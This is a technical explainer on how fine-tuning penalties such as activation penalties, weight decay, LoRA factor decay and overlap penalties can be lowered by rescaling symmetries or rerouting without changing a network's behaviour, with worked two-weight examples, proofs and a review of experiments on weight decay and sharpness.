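# How a fine-tuning penalty can be met by changing the measurement instead of the behaviour

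## What it means to satisfy a penalty by changing the measurement

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that has already learned a general task, usually on a smaller set of examples that teach it a new skill or manner. An optimiser, most often a variant of gradient descent, adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Developers usually want more than a low loss on those examples. They may also want the model to stay honest, or to pick up no harmful habits from a narrow data set, but nobody has a formula for honesty. They can instead choose a quantity that they can compute from the network and expect to vary with the property they care about, and add it to the loss with some weight λ. This added term is called a proxy penalty, and its reading is the value of the measured quantity for a given model.

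When the reading falls, the model may have changed as the developers hoped, or it may behave exactly as before while the measured quantity has shrunk, shifted or rotated. In the second case, training has met the penalty by changing the measurement. A measurement freedom is a change that alters the reading but not the behaviour (some papers use the term "gauge freedom").

The architecture of language models allows many ways for a measurement to change while the behaviour stays the same. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector of activations for each token from layer to layer. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Normalisation layers between these layers divide their input by its own size, so the next computation receives the vector's direction but not its length. Doubling the input to a normalisation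 layer leaves its output the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A measurement that depends on the length of hidden states can therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix fixed and learns an added product BA of two much smaller matrices. A and B affect the output only through this product, so multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 changes the sizes of both matrices without changing what the model does.

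The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum of P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all outcomes t, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Developers use it to keep a fine-tuned model's next-token predictions close to those of the original model. Because it compares outputs, rescaling inside the network can't change it unless the outputs change.

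### A unit with two weights

Two weights are enough to show the problem. Take a unit that multiplies a number x by a, applies the ReLU function, and multiplies the result by b:

y = b·ReLU(a·x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Let a, b and x all be positive, and let the mean of x² be 1. The ReLU then always returns its input unchanged, so y = abx, and the unit's whole behaviour is multiplication by ab.

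Suppose a developer wants the unit to respond less strongly to x, and penalises the mean square of the activation ReLU(ax), which equals a². At a = 4 and b = 1, the reading is 16. Dividing a by 100 and multiplying b by 100 lowers the reading to 0.0016, but the product ab is still 4 and every output is unchanged.

Replacing a with ca and b with b/c works for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) point out in *Path-SGD* that the same rescaling works for any hidden unit in a ReLU network. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the function the network computes.

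### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997) with the more familiar version, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. It also retells the story of a bounty on rats in French colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for each tail as proof of a dead rat, so the catchers kept handing in tails but cut them from live rats, which they released to breed.

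Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They do not discuss network symmetries, so judging how well each mechanism fits the two-weight unit requires comparing their simple models with the unit.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. This fits the penalty badly because the reading a² is an exact function of the weights and has no noise to select for.

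In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. This description partly fits the case here, since a² tracks the strength of the response as long as b stays near 1, and b = 100 is far from 1. But the relation fails well before that extreme. At c = 0.9 the reading has already fallen by 19 per cent, while the response has not changed.

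The causal variant fits much better, specifically the subcase that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Someone sets the metric directly and changes nothing else, like a teacher who alters the grades instead of teaching. Rescaling a and b changes a² in the same way.

Their adversarial variant involves an agent with goals of its own, and it includes the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In the formal model the regulator's incentive turns the agent's goal into the old goal plus the regulator's metric. The agent then finds some cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed, or had taken to be constant, and changes that. A loss with an added penalty has the same form, and in the two-weight unit the overlooked cause is c, the way the total scale splits between a and b. Gradient descent has no goals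 and outwits nobody, so the resemblance is one of structure only. (A commentary on the taxonomy, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, which is a fair reason to prefer the narrower "metric manipulation" here.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. A pure rescaling fits the weak law, because optimising the penalty this way doesn't improve the behaviour but leaves it no worse. This result needs no assumption about tails, though, because the measurement can be changed without changing the behaviour at every setting of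 the weights.

### Symmetries, orbits and the effective penalty

Let θ denote all the parameters of a network and f_θ the function it computes. A symmetry is a transformation g of the parameters that leaves this function unchanged, so f_gθ(x) = f_θ(x) for every θ and every input x. Symmetries form a group G, which means that chaining two symmetries or reversing one gives another symmetry, and that doing nothing counts as one. The orbit of θ is the set of all parameter settings gθ for g in G. For the two-weight unit, the orbit of (4, 1) is the curve ab = 4.

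*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys what is known about these groups. One can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers, or between B and A in the LoRA product BA, without changing the output. The same insertion works for the query and key matrices in a transformer's attention mechanism, because they enter the attention scores only through their product. The weights that feed a normalisation layer can often be rescaled without compensating elsewhere. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the output of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so one can add the same vector to every row of the weights that produce the scores.

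Those symmetries are exact and hold for every input. The survey also covers weaker symmetries, which preserve outputs only on a given batch of data. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) studies these data-dependent symmetries. If two models agree on the thousand prompts a developer tests, they may still differ on others.

Now let R be a penalty, never negative. Its effective penalty is the lowest reading available on the orbit:

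R_eff(θ) = inf R(gθ), taken over all g in G.

The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that the reading reaches or approaches. If a loss L depends on θ only through the function f_θ, then minimising L + λR over all parameters gives the same optimal value as minimising L + λR_eff.

The proof takes a few lines. Doing nothing is a symmetry, so R_eff(θ) ≤ R(θ) everywhere, and the optimum with R_eff cannot be higher than the optimum with R. For the other direction take any θ and any small ε > 0. By the definition of the infimum some g gives R(gθ) ≤ R_eff(θ) + ε. Since L(gθ) = L(θ), it follows that

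L(gθ) + λR(gθ) ≤ L(θ) + λR_eff(θ) + λε.

The optimum with R is therefore at most the right-hand side for every θ and ε. Letting ε go to zero and taking the lowest value over θ shows that the two optima are equal.

So the developer writes down R, but the optimal value is the one R_eff would give. If R_eff has the same value for every function, the penalty is void, because it only adds a constant to the objective and ranks no behaviour above any other. This result concerns only optimal values, and there may be no setting that attains them. For example, with the penalty a², the infimum on every orbit is 0, but no positive a attains it.

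The effective penalty is closely related to what mathematicians studying weight penalties call the representation cost. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define this as the lowest parameter cost among all settings that realise a given function, and they note the same equality of optimal values. The effective penalty is instead a minimum over one orbit, which contains only the settings that the listed symmetries can reach and may omit others that compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues give a small example, the ReLU neuron max(0, ax + b), where b is now an added constant. It outputs zero everywhere both when (a, b) is (0, 0) and when it is (0, −1), yet no rescaling or permutation leads from one setting to the other. When the list of symmetries is incomplete, the effective penalty is therefore only an upper bound on the representation cost. For the two-weight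 unit the list is complete, since any two positive settings with the same product ab lie on one orbit.

Such an infimum may be difficult to compute in practice, according to *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024), but some cases are easier. Neyshabur and colleagues show that a single forward pass through the network is enough to compute the minimum, over all rescalings, of the largest norm of incoming weights at any unit. In the two-weight unit, that norm is the larger of a and b, and its minimum on the orbit is √(ab), which is 2 for the starting weights.

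### Three penalties on the same unit

Each penalty below looks like a reasonable way to discourage a unit from responding too strongly. The table shows their values along the orbit ab = 4.

| Penalty | a = 4, b = 1 | a = b = 2 | a = 0.04, b = 100 | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 16 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| a² + b² | 17 | 8 | about 10,000 | 2ab = 8 |
| a²b² | 16 | 16 | 16 | a²b² = 16 |

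The activation penalty a² is void, because its effective penalty is 0 whatever the product ab may be.

The sum a² + b² is weight decay, the most common penalty on the size of weights, applied to this unit. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, a² + b² is at least 2ab, with equality when a = b. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to show that this penalty favours balanced weights. Rescaling can therefore lower the penalty from 17 to 8, but no further. The remaining penalty does apply to behaviour, but it differs from the formula the developer wrote in that it grows in proportion to the strength of the response.

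The product a²b² is an invariant penalty. Rescaling cannot move it, and the only way to lower it is to lower ab.

To see how these differences affect a trained model, suppose the data follow y = 4x and λ = 0.5. A unit with slope k = ab has a mean squared error of (k − 4)², because the mean of x² is 1. A developer who assumes b is fixed at 1 would expect the penalty a² to reduce the slope to about 2.67. If b is free, the total loss can get arbitrarily close to zero at a slope of 4, as if there were no penalty. With a penalty of a² + b², the best slope is 3.5. With a²b², it is about 2.67, as the developer expected.

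The partial escape widens with depth. In a chain of n positive weights whose product is k, the smallest possible sum of squares is n·k^(2/n). Doubling k therefore doubles the minimum penalty when n = 2 but raises it by only 15 per cent when n = 10. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting Invariant Regularizations*, derive the corresponding formula for whole layers. They conclude that weight decay is ineffective for deep networks, and propose a regulariser whose main term is the product of the layers' squared norms, which for the two-weight unit is a²b². "Ineffective" is a little strong, because by their own formula weight decay still penalises a larger k at any finite depth, though weakly in a deep network.

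### What counts as evidence of an escape

These results show that a freedom exists, but not that an optimiser will use it, because a result about optimal values doesn't determine where a training run goes or how fast. Gradient descent is sensitive to its position on an orbit. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from a balanced starting point and from a rescaled version that computed the same function. The rescaled start did far worse. They also show that a single update can make two equivalent networks compute very different functions. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) makes the same point about gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

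Under gradient flow, the loss alone changes a² and b² in the two-weight unit at equal rates, so the difference a² − b² keeps its starting value of 15. The invariant penalty λa²b² also preserves this difference because it depends only on ab. Under λ(a² + b²), the difference shrinks as 15·e^(−4λt), where t is training time, and the weights move quickly towards balance. The optimiser therefore does lower this penalty by rebalancing the weights, which doesn't require changing ab.

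Under the void penalty, λa², the difference falls at the rate 4λa², so it falls more slowly as a shrinks. If the loss holds ab at 4, the reading drops from 16 to 1 by the time λt is about 2.7, but reaches 0.1 only when λt is about 200, and 0.0016 when it is about 780,000. A penalty that is provably void can therefore look merely leaky in a training run of ordinary length. Other optimisers follow different paths, so these times need not hold for them. The widely used Adam, for example, scales its steps separately for each weight.

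Showing that an optimiser met the penalty by changing the measurement requires observations from an actual run. The reading should have fallen while the behaviour stayed the same, and undoing the suspected rescaling should restore the old reading. Without that last check, something else could have caused the fall.

That other cause is rerouting, in which the model produces the same behaviour through something that the penalty does not measure. For example, suppose a network has two units, y = b₁·ReLU(a₁x) + b₂·ReLU(a₂x), and the penalty applies only to the first, through the rescaling-invariant term a₁²b₁². The first unit starts at (a₁, b₁) = (4, 1) and the second at (a₂, b₂) = (0.01, 0). The second unit contributes nothing yet, but gradient descent can make b₂ grow because a₂ is not zero. The penalty term starts at 16, and no rescaling can lower it. Training can still reduce it to 0 without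 changing the final function, by shrinking the first unit to nothing while the second grows until a₂b₂ = 4. The units can also share the function. Kobialka and colleagues describe how a network with spare neurons can divide one neuron's contribution among several copies in any proportions, and an even split here gives a penalty term of 4.

Deleting the measured unit distinguishes rescaling from rerouting. Deletion removes the whole response after the rescaling to a = 0.04 and b = 100, but changes nothing after complete rerouting. In the rerouted network, the reading of 0 is correct for the measured unit, which is inactive, but the penalty covers too little of the network. Making the penalty invariant to rescaling cannot fix that. A language model could similarly reach a harmful answer through features that nobody had thought to block.

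The deletion test is also safer than asking whether a symmetry was involved, because an exact symmetry can produce rerouting. Kobialka and colleagues list rotations among the exact symmetries of a linear network with several hidden units, and these two units are linear as long as everything stays positive. Rotating the pairs (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) through the same right angle is an exact symmetry, but it moves the whole computation from the measured unit to the unmeasured one.

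## Weight decay in networks that ignore the scale of their weights

In the two-weight unit, weight decay had an effective penalty above zero because shrinking one weight forced the other to grow. Weights that feed a normalisation layer can shrink without changing anything else in the network, because the layer divides out their scale.

Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what this means for weight decay. His main example is batch normalisation, which takes a unit's inputs over a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. For a weight vector w and a batch of data X, the result is

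(Xw − μ(Xw)) / σ(Xw).

Replacing w with αw, for any α > 0, multiplies the top and the bottom by α, and the two factors cancel. If L(w) is the loss without the penalty and ‖w‖ is the length of w, then

L(αw) + λ‖αw‖² = L(w) + λα²‖w‖².

Because rescaling the weights doesn't change the network's function, penalising αw with strength λ gives the same total loss as penalising w with strength λα². If a developer doubles λ, dividing the weights by √2 cancels the change exactly, and the best function stays the same. The orbit of w is the ray from the origin through w. Scaling down the weights along any such ray brings the penalty arbitrarily close to 0, so the penalty doesn't favour one function over another.

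No weights attain that infimum, because the formula becomes 0/0 at w = 0. Real layers also add a small constant to the variance, often 0.00001, which breaks the symmetry for very small weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the variance of Xw is ‖w‖², so the constant starts to matter when ‖w‖ falls to about 0.003. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use in some form, has the same symmetry when the whole weight matrix is scaled by the same factor.

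### How weight decay changes training

Although the penalty is void, developers who change λ do get different networks. The explanation is in the gradients. Differentiating L(αw) = L(w) with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

w·∇L(w) = 0,

so the gradient of the loss is orthogonal to w. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives α∇L(αw) = ∇L(w), so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

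The gradient of the penalty points along w, while the gradient of the loss is at right angles to it. Weight decay therefore only rescales the weights, which leaves the function unchanged. It still affects how the loss changes the weights, because a step of fixed size turns a short vector further than a long one. If w = ‖w‖u, where u has length 1, then a step of −η∇L(w), with learning rate η, has length η‖∇L(u)‖/‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ again gives the change in direction, which is the same as a step with learning rate η/‖w‖² would produce on weights of length 1. Weight decay raises this effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², by shrinking w.

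The length of w then settles where growth and decay balance. Each gradient step is at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras it makes w longer. From here on, let λ be the strength of a penalty written as (λ/2)‖w‖², so that one step of decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Let G be the mean squared length of the gradient at ‖w‖ = 1, including the noise from sampling batches. On average,

‖w_{t+1}‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w_t‖² + η²G/‖w_t‖².

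Setting the two lengths equal, and ignoring the tiny term in (ηλ)², gives the equilibrium for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

‖w‖⁴ = ηG/(2λ).

At this length, each step changes w by a fraction η√G/‖w‖² of its length, which equals √(2ηλ) and does not depend on G. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, the length settles near 3.2 and each step turns w by about 0.01 radians. Quadrupling λ shortens w to about 2.2 and doubles the turn per step. The length takes on the order of 1/(4ηλ) steps to settle, which is 5,000 with the original λ.

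Van Laarhoven's paper gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as √(η/λ), which must be a slip. His fourth-root law for the length of w implies √(ηλ), and only that form agrees with his advice to keep η proportional to 1/λ. Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019), in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*, arrive at √(2ηλ) for the relative step. They also object, correctly, that he assumes gradients do not flow back through the mean and standard deviation. The fourth-root law still holds, because his model assumes the gradients average to zero, which makes them orthogonal to w on average.

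Without weight decay, ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²G per step. The effective learning rate therefore falls towards zero as 1/√(2Gt), where t is the number of steps, regardless of η.

### Tests of the scale explanation

Van Laarhoven tested his theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, using a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalisation. Test error was roughly constant along the lines where the theory predicts a constant effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, λ had almost no influence, except when it was large enough for the decay term to make up a sizeable part of each update.

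Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes ran the reverse experiment in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (2021). They trained three image classifiers without weight decay, but after each epoch (one pass through the data) they rescaled the weights to match the norms from a run with weight decay. The resulting learning curves roughly matched those of the runs with weight decay. Rescaling does not immediately change what a normalised layer computes, so the benefit has to come from its effect on later training steps. The two experiments are good evidence that weight decay works through the scale of the weights in these networks.

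A developer can therefore also learn little about the function from a low reading. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) compared training runs of a ResNet-18 image classifier that ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss. Test error still differed, and was lower in the runs that had started with a large learning rate. Their explanation doesn't need exact scale invariance. On data that a network can classify perfectly, the usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the gradient noise fades with it. Weight decay stops that growth and so maintains the noise. They conjecture that this noise penalises how sharply the network's output responds to changes in its weights, and their experiments support this but do not prove it.

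Holding the length of w constant removes the side effect, but this isn't always an improvement. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on random labels for CIFAR-10 images and drew new labels 500 times. With layer normalisation alone, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and the network got worse at learning each new set. Holding the weights at a fixed norm prevented this. In agents learning to play Atari games, however, the falling effective learning rate helped. A constant rate did worse, and a schedule that deliberately lowered the rate more steeply did better than either.

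### Adam and decoupled weight decay

Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the length of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖². The equilibrium weight norm depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay.

If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient, λw, by the same running estimate of gradient size. That estimate is proportional to 1/‖w‖, so dividing by it strengthens decay by a factor of ‖w‖. Each step then adds a constant amount to ‖w‖² and removes an amount proportional to λ‖w‖³, and van Laarhoven finds that ‖w‖³ settles at a value proportional to η/λ.

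AdamW, the variant that most language-model developers adopted, applies the decay separately. It multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step and leaves the running estimates out of it, an arrangement that goes by the name of decoupled weight decay. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, treat the updates as a random walk. If w has C coordinates, each update adds about η²C to ‖w‖² and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖², so

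‖w‖² = ηC/(2λ).

| Optimiser | Length at equilibrium | Relative change per step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | ‖w‖⁴ ∝ η/λ | ∝ √(ηλ) |
| Adam, penalty in the loss | ‖w‖³ ∝ η/λ | ∝ (η²λ)^(1/3) |
| AdamW | ‖w‖² ∝ η/λ | ∝ √(ηλ) |

AdamW's decay is not strictly a proxy penalty, because it isn't the gradient of any term in the loss. Under Adam with a penalty in the loss, layers with different gradient sizes rotate at different speeds, whereas under AdamW the rotation per step doesn't depend on gradient size. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi attribute part of AdamW's advantage to the balance this creates between layers. Bjorck and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty's gradient can outweigh the loss gradient in Adam's running averages. On language and reinforcement-learning tasks, they found AdamW easier to tune but no better than a well-tuned penalty in the loss. Both effects could be real, and neither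 has much to do with preferring simple functions.

### What weight decay does in language models

This account applies less clearly to language models, because not all of a transformer's weights are scale-invariant. Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026), in *Measuring the Local Shape of Learning-Rate Transfer Curves*, list as scale-invariant the weights directly before a normalisation layer, and the query and key matrices in models that normalise queries and keys. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, treat most weight matrices as scale-invariant, which overstates how many are scale-invariant individually. Each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state, so shrinking one layer's output matrix reduces that layer's share of the sum. The next normalisation layer cancels the change only if the token embeddings and all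 the output matrices shrink by the same factor. The effective learning rate is therefore an approximation for language models, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

Developers like to tune the learning rate η on a small model and reuse it on a large one. A popular rule for this, the maximal update parameterisation or μP, divides Adam's learning rate by m when the layers become m times wider. If the weight decay λ stays the same, the relative change per step at equilibrium, √(ηλ), falls by a factor of √m. If developers also multiply λ by m, the relative change stays constant. The theory behind μP calls for keeping λ the same, but several groups found that learning rates transfer well only when λ is multiplied by m.

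Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They trained LLaMA-style language models of different widths and measured how much each update changed a layer's output. μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do, by a factor that grows with width. This held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the factor was close to 1 at every width, so equal relative updates produced equal changes in output, and weight decay kept the relative updates equal. They describe weight decay as mainly a second setting for the learning rate. They found that without weight decay, relative updates eventually stop depending on the chosen learning rate, in line with the 1/√(2Gt) law above.

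Yang and colleagues tested whether the effective learning rate predicts better than the nominal one. They trained GPT-2-style models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens, and used short runs of the largest model to predict its best learning rate at 100 billion tokens. With a budget of 13 per cent of the full run, the model would need 17 per cent more compute to reach the best loss if its learning rate were predicted from nominal rates, and 1.2 per cent more if it were predicted from effective rates. With a budget of 55 per cent of the full run, these figures fell to 1.5 and 0.75 per cent. They attribute the difference to how long weight norms take to settle. For AdamW this takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps, or nearly 17,000 steps at η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, and longer at smaller learning rates.

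The random-walk picture describes this early phase poorly. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked the weights of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Their scale followed a moving target proportional to √(η/λ), but 88 to 94 per cent of the early growth came from updates that pointed consistently outwards, and very little from noise. This is consistent with the orthogonality result, which concerns the raw gradient. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps need not be at right angles to w even when the gradient is.

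Recent training recipes adjust weight decay to control the size of the weights. Under AdamW, the equilibrium length of the weights is proportional to √(η/λ), so it falls when the learning rate η falls towards the end of a run. Making the decay coefficient λ proportional to η keeps the equilibrium length constant, because each step then removes a fraction of the weights proportional to η², and growth and decay shrink together. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tests such a rule and cites Inkling, a large model from Thinking Machines Lab. The company trained Inkling using the optimiser Muon with a decay step proportional to η², and reported that the overall weight size stayed stable across training lengths.

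*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) instead uses a decay rate of ω/t at step t, where ω is a constant, and finds that this consistently beats constant decay. The weights can be seen as a sum of past updates. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, updates older than about 1/λ steps have mostly faded. Under the ω/t schedule, this window grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far.

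D'Angelo and colleagues write that weight decay, in its modern role, is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". For language models that see most of their data once, they report that it has no regularising effect and only changes the effective learning rate and makes training more stable in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Their experiments on image classifiers and language models can't support a claim as broad as "never". In networks without normalisation, the penalty does change which function is optimal.

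### Scale that moves between layers

In a plain ReLU network, scale can't disappear, but it can move from one layer to another. Liu and colleagues minimise weight decay over all such moves. For n layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_n, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the minimum is

n·(‖W₁‖²·‖W₂‖²·…·‖W_n‖²)^(1/n),

and the penalty attains it when all layers have the same norm. They write that doubling one layer's norm raises this minimum by a factor of only 2^(1/n). Their formula actually gives 2^(2/n), which for sixteen layers is an increase of 9 per cent instead of 4. Either factor approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, and this is their reason for calling weight decay ineffective.

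The ratio is a poor guide, though. For large n, the earlier minimum of n·k^(2/n) for a chain of n positive weights with product k is close to

n + 2·ln k.

Doubling k still adds about 1.4 to the penalty however deep the chain gets. The ratio approaches 1 only because n grows, and n is the same for every positive k. In the earlier task of fitting y = 4x with a weight of 0.5 on the sum of squares, the best slope was 3.5 for two weights. It is about 3.83 for ten, and in the limit of great depth the best positive slope is 3.87, so the penalty still keeps the slope slightly below 4.

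The constant n also matters when comparing these networks with one that outputs zero, which avoids the constant by setting every weight to zero. With thirty weights, the best positive slope has a total loss of about 16.4, while a slope of zero has a loss of 16, so the optimum is the network with all its weights at zero. A penalty with this optimum can hardly be called void, although gradient descent may never reach it because the positive slope is still a local minimum.

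The regulariser that Liu and colleagues propose has one term for the product of the layers' squared norms and another that favours sparse weights within each layer after dividing out that layer's scale. The product becomes enormous in very deep networks, so they take its logarithm. For the chain, this logarithm is 2·ln k, which in the limit of great depth is also the part of weight decay's effective penalty that depends on the slope. Unlike with weight decay, shifting scale between layers cannot lower their penalty.

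The gains from the new penalty are modest. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers classified 97.66 per cent of test images correctly, against 96.98 with weight decay. Under a ten-step adversarial attack, which alters the images slightly to cause errors, the figures were 90.09 and 87.68. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.72 to 91.06 per cent for a sixteen-layer network and from 92.22 to 92.45 for a 28-layer residual network, but a rival method that keeps weight matrices nearly orthogonal reached 92.86 on the residual network. Under the weakest ten-step attack on that network, accuracy was 16.71 per cent with the new penalty and 21.25 with weight decay. The sparsity term could account for some of the gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance. For convolutional networks, the penalty also loses part of its invariance because it weights the final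 layer differently.

The product term can also fail in modern architectures, even though moving scale between layers leaves it unchanged. If any layer's output is normalised, training can shrink that layer's weights alone and reduce the whole product towards zero without changing the network's function. The logarithmic version then has no lower bound.

### Weight decay on LoRA factors

With LoRA, a layer computes with W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the fixed original matrix. The usual weight decay on both factors is ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). Its effective penalty is the nuclear norm of BA, written ‖BA‖_*, which is the sum of the singular values of BA. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions.)

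To prove this, write BA = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal and contains the singular values. The sum of the singular values is the trace of UᵀBAV, so

‖BA‖_* = tr(UᵀB·AV) ≤ ‖UᵀB‖·‖AV‖ ≤ ‖B‖·‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, the second holds because multiplying by orthonormal columns cannot increase a norm, and the third is the balancing inequality from the two-weight unit. Choosing B = UΣ^(1/2) and A = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ makes all three equalities and leaves the product unchanged.

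Rebalancing A and B can therefore lower this penalty only as far as the nuclear norm of BA, which is zero only when BA = 0. The penalty also favours updates that use few directions. An update with singular values 3 and 1 has a minimum penalty of 4, while one with a single singular value of √10 has the same sum of squared entries but a minimum penalty of about 3.16. A normalisation layer after W₀ + BA doesn't generally make the penalty ineffective either, because W₀ cannot shrink along with BA. Decay on LoRA factors pulls the model back towards the original weights, rather than towards zero as ordinary weight decay does.

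In a short run, that pull may be too weak to notice. With AdamW at η = 0.0002 and λ = 0.01, a thousand steps of decay shrink each factor by only 0.2 per cent. The nuclear norm describes what the penalty favours at an optimum, and fine-tuning may stop long before the penalty has much effect.

### Penalising one factor alone

A penalty on A alone can be lowered by rescaling A and B, without changing their product BA. O-LoRA, a method for fine-tuning one model on a series of tasks, trains a separate adapter (a pair A, B) for each task and penalises overlap between the new A and the earlier ones. In squared form, such a penalty is ‖A_old·Aᵀ‖², the sum of the squared inner products between old and new rows. Multiplying A by c and B by 1/c multiplies the penalty by c² and leaves BA unchanged, so a small enough c brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

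Suppose the old adapter has the single row (1, 0), and the new one has A = (1, 1) and B = 1. The reading is 1. Rescaling to A = (0.1, 0.1) and B = 10 lowers the reading to 0.01, but the product BA is still (1, 1) and the angle between the old and new rows is still 45 degrees, so the overlap that the penalty was meant to discourage has not changed.

Gradient descent may not take this route, at least not at first. The penalty's gradient shrinks only the part of A that lies in the old directions, which turns A away from them, as the developer intended. If the new task doesn't depend on those directions, training can stop using them. If it does, the loss keeps their contribution to BA in place, and the penalty is lowest when that part of A is small and the matching part of B is large. The adapter then behaves like the two-weight unit under the penalty a², where the reading kept falling, but more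 and more slowly.

The derivation so far shows only what the penalty permits. To detect this in a real run, a developer would record the norms of A and B and the angle between the old and new rows, then check whether the penalty's measurement falls while the angle stays steady.

A little weight decay on both factors stops rescaling from driving the penalty to zero. In the two-weight unit, weight decay of 0.005·(a² + b²) has an effective penalty of 0.01·ab. Adding it to the void penalty 0.5·a² gives 0.505·a² + 0.005·b², whose minimum for a fixed product ab is 2·√(0.505 × 0.005)·ab, or about 0.1·ab. The combination is ten times as strong as the weight decay by itself, because b can no longer grow without adding to the penalty. Measuring the overlap on the product, as ‖BA·A_oldᵀ‖², removes the rescaling route, since exchanging scale between A and B cannot change BA.

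## Penalties on the sharpness of a minimum

Weight decay measures the weights themselves. A sharpness penalty measures how fast the loss rises when the weights are perturbed. If a small perturbation raises the training loss a lot, the weights lie in a sharp minimum, and if it makes little difference, the minimum is flat. With L for the training loss and ρ for the size of the perturbation, the usual definition is

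S(w) = max L(w + ε) − L(w), taken over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

At a minimum of the loss, S(w) is close to (ρ²/2)·λ_max when ρ is small. λ_max is the curvature in the steepest direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

Developers care about sharpness because they hope that flat minima generalise, meaning that the network also does well on data outside its training set. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. Weights in a flat region need little precision, so they can be described briefly, and a model with a short description has less room to overfit. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes a more geometric argument, which treats the loss surface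 on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training surface. Where the surface is flat, the shift changes the loss very little. Early experiments also supported the idea, since networks trained with very large batches tended to end in sharper minima and do worse on test data.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this into a training method called SAM, which minimises the highest loss within distance ρ of w. That maximum equals L(w) + S(w), so SAM adds a sharpness penalty to the ordinary loss. Each step moves uphill to w + ε, where ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖, then computes the gradient there and uses it to update w. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one. Foret and colleagues reported better accuracy on image classification and several fine-tuning tasks.

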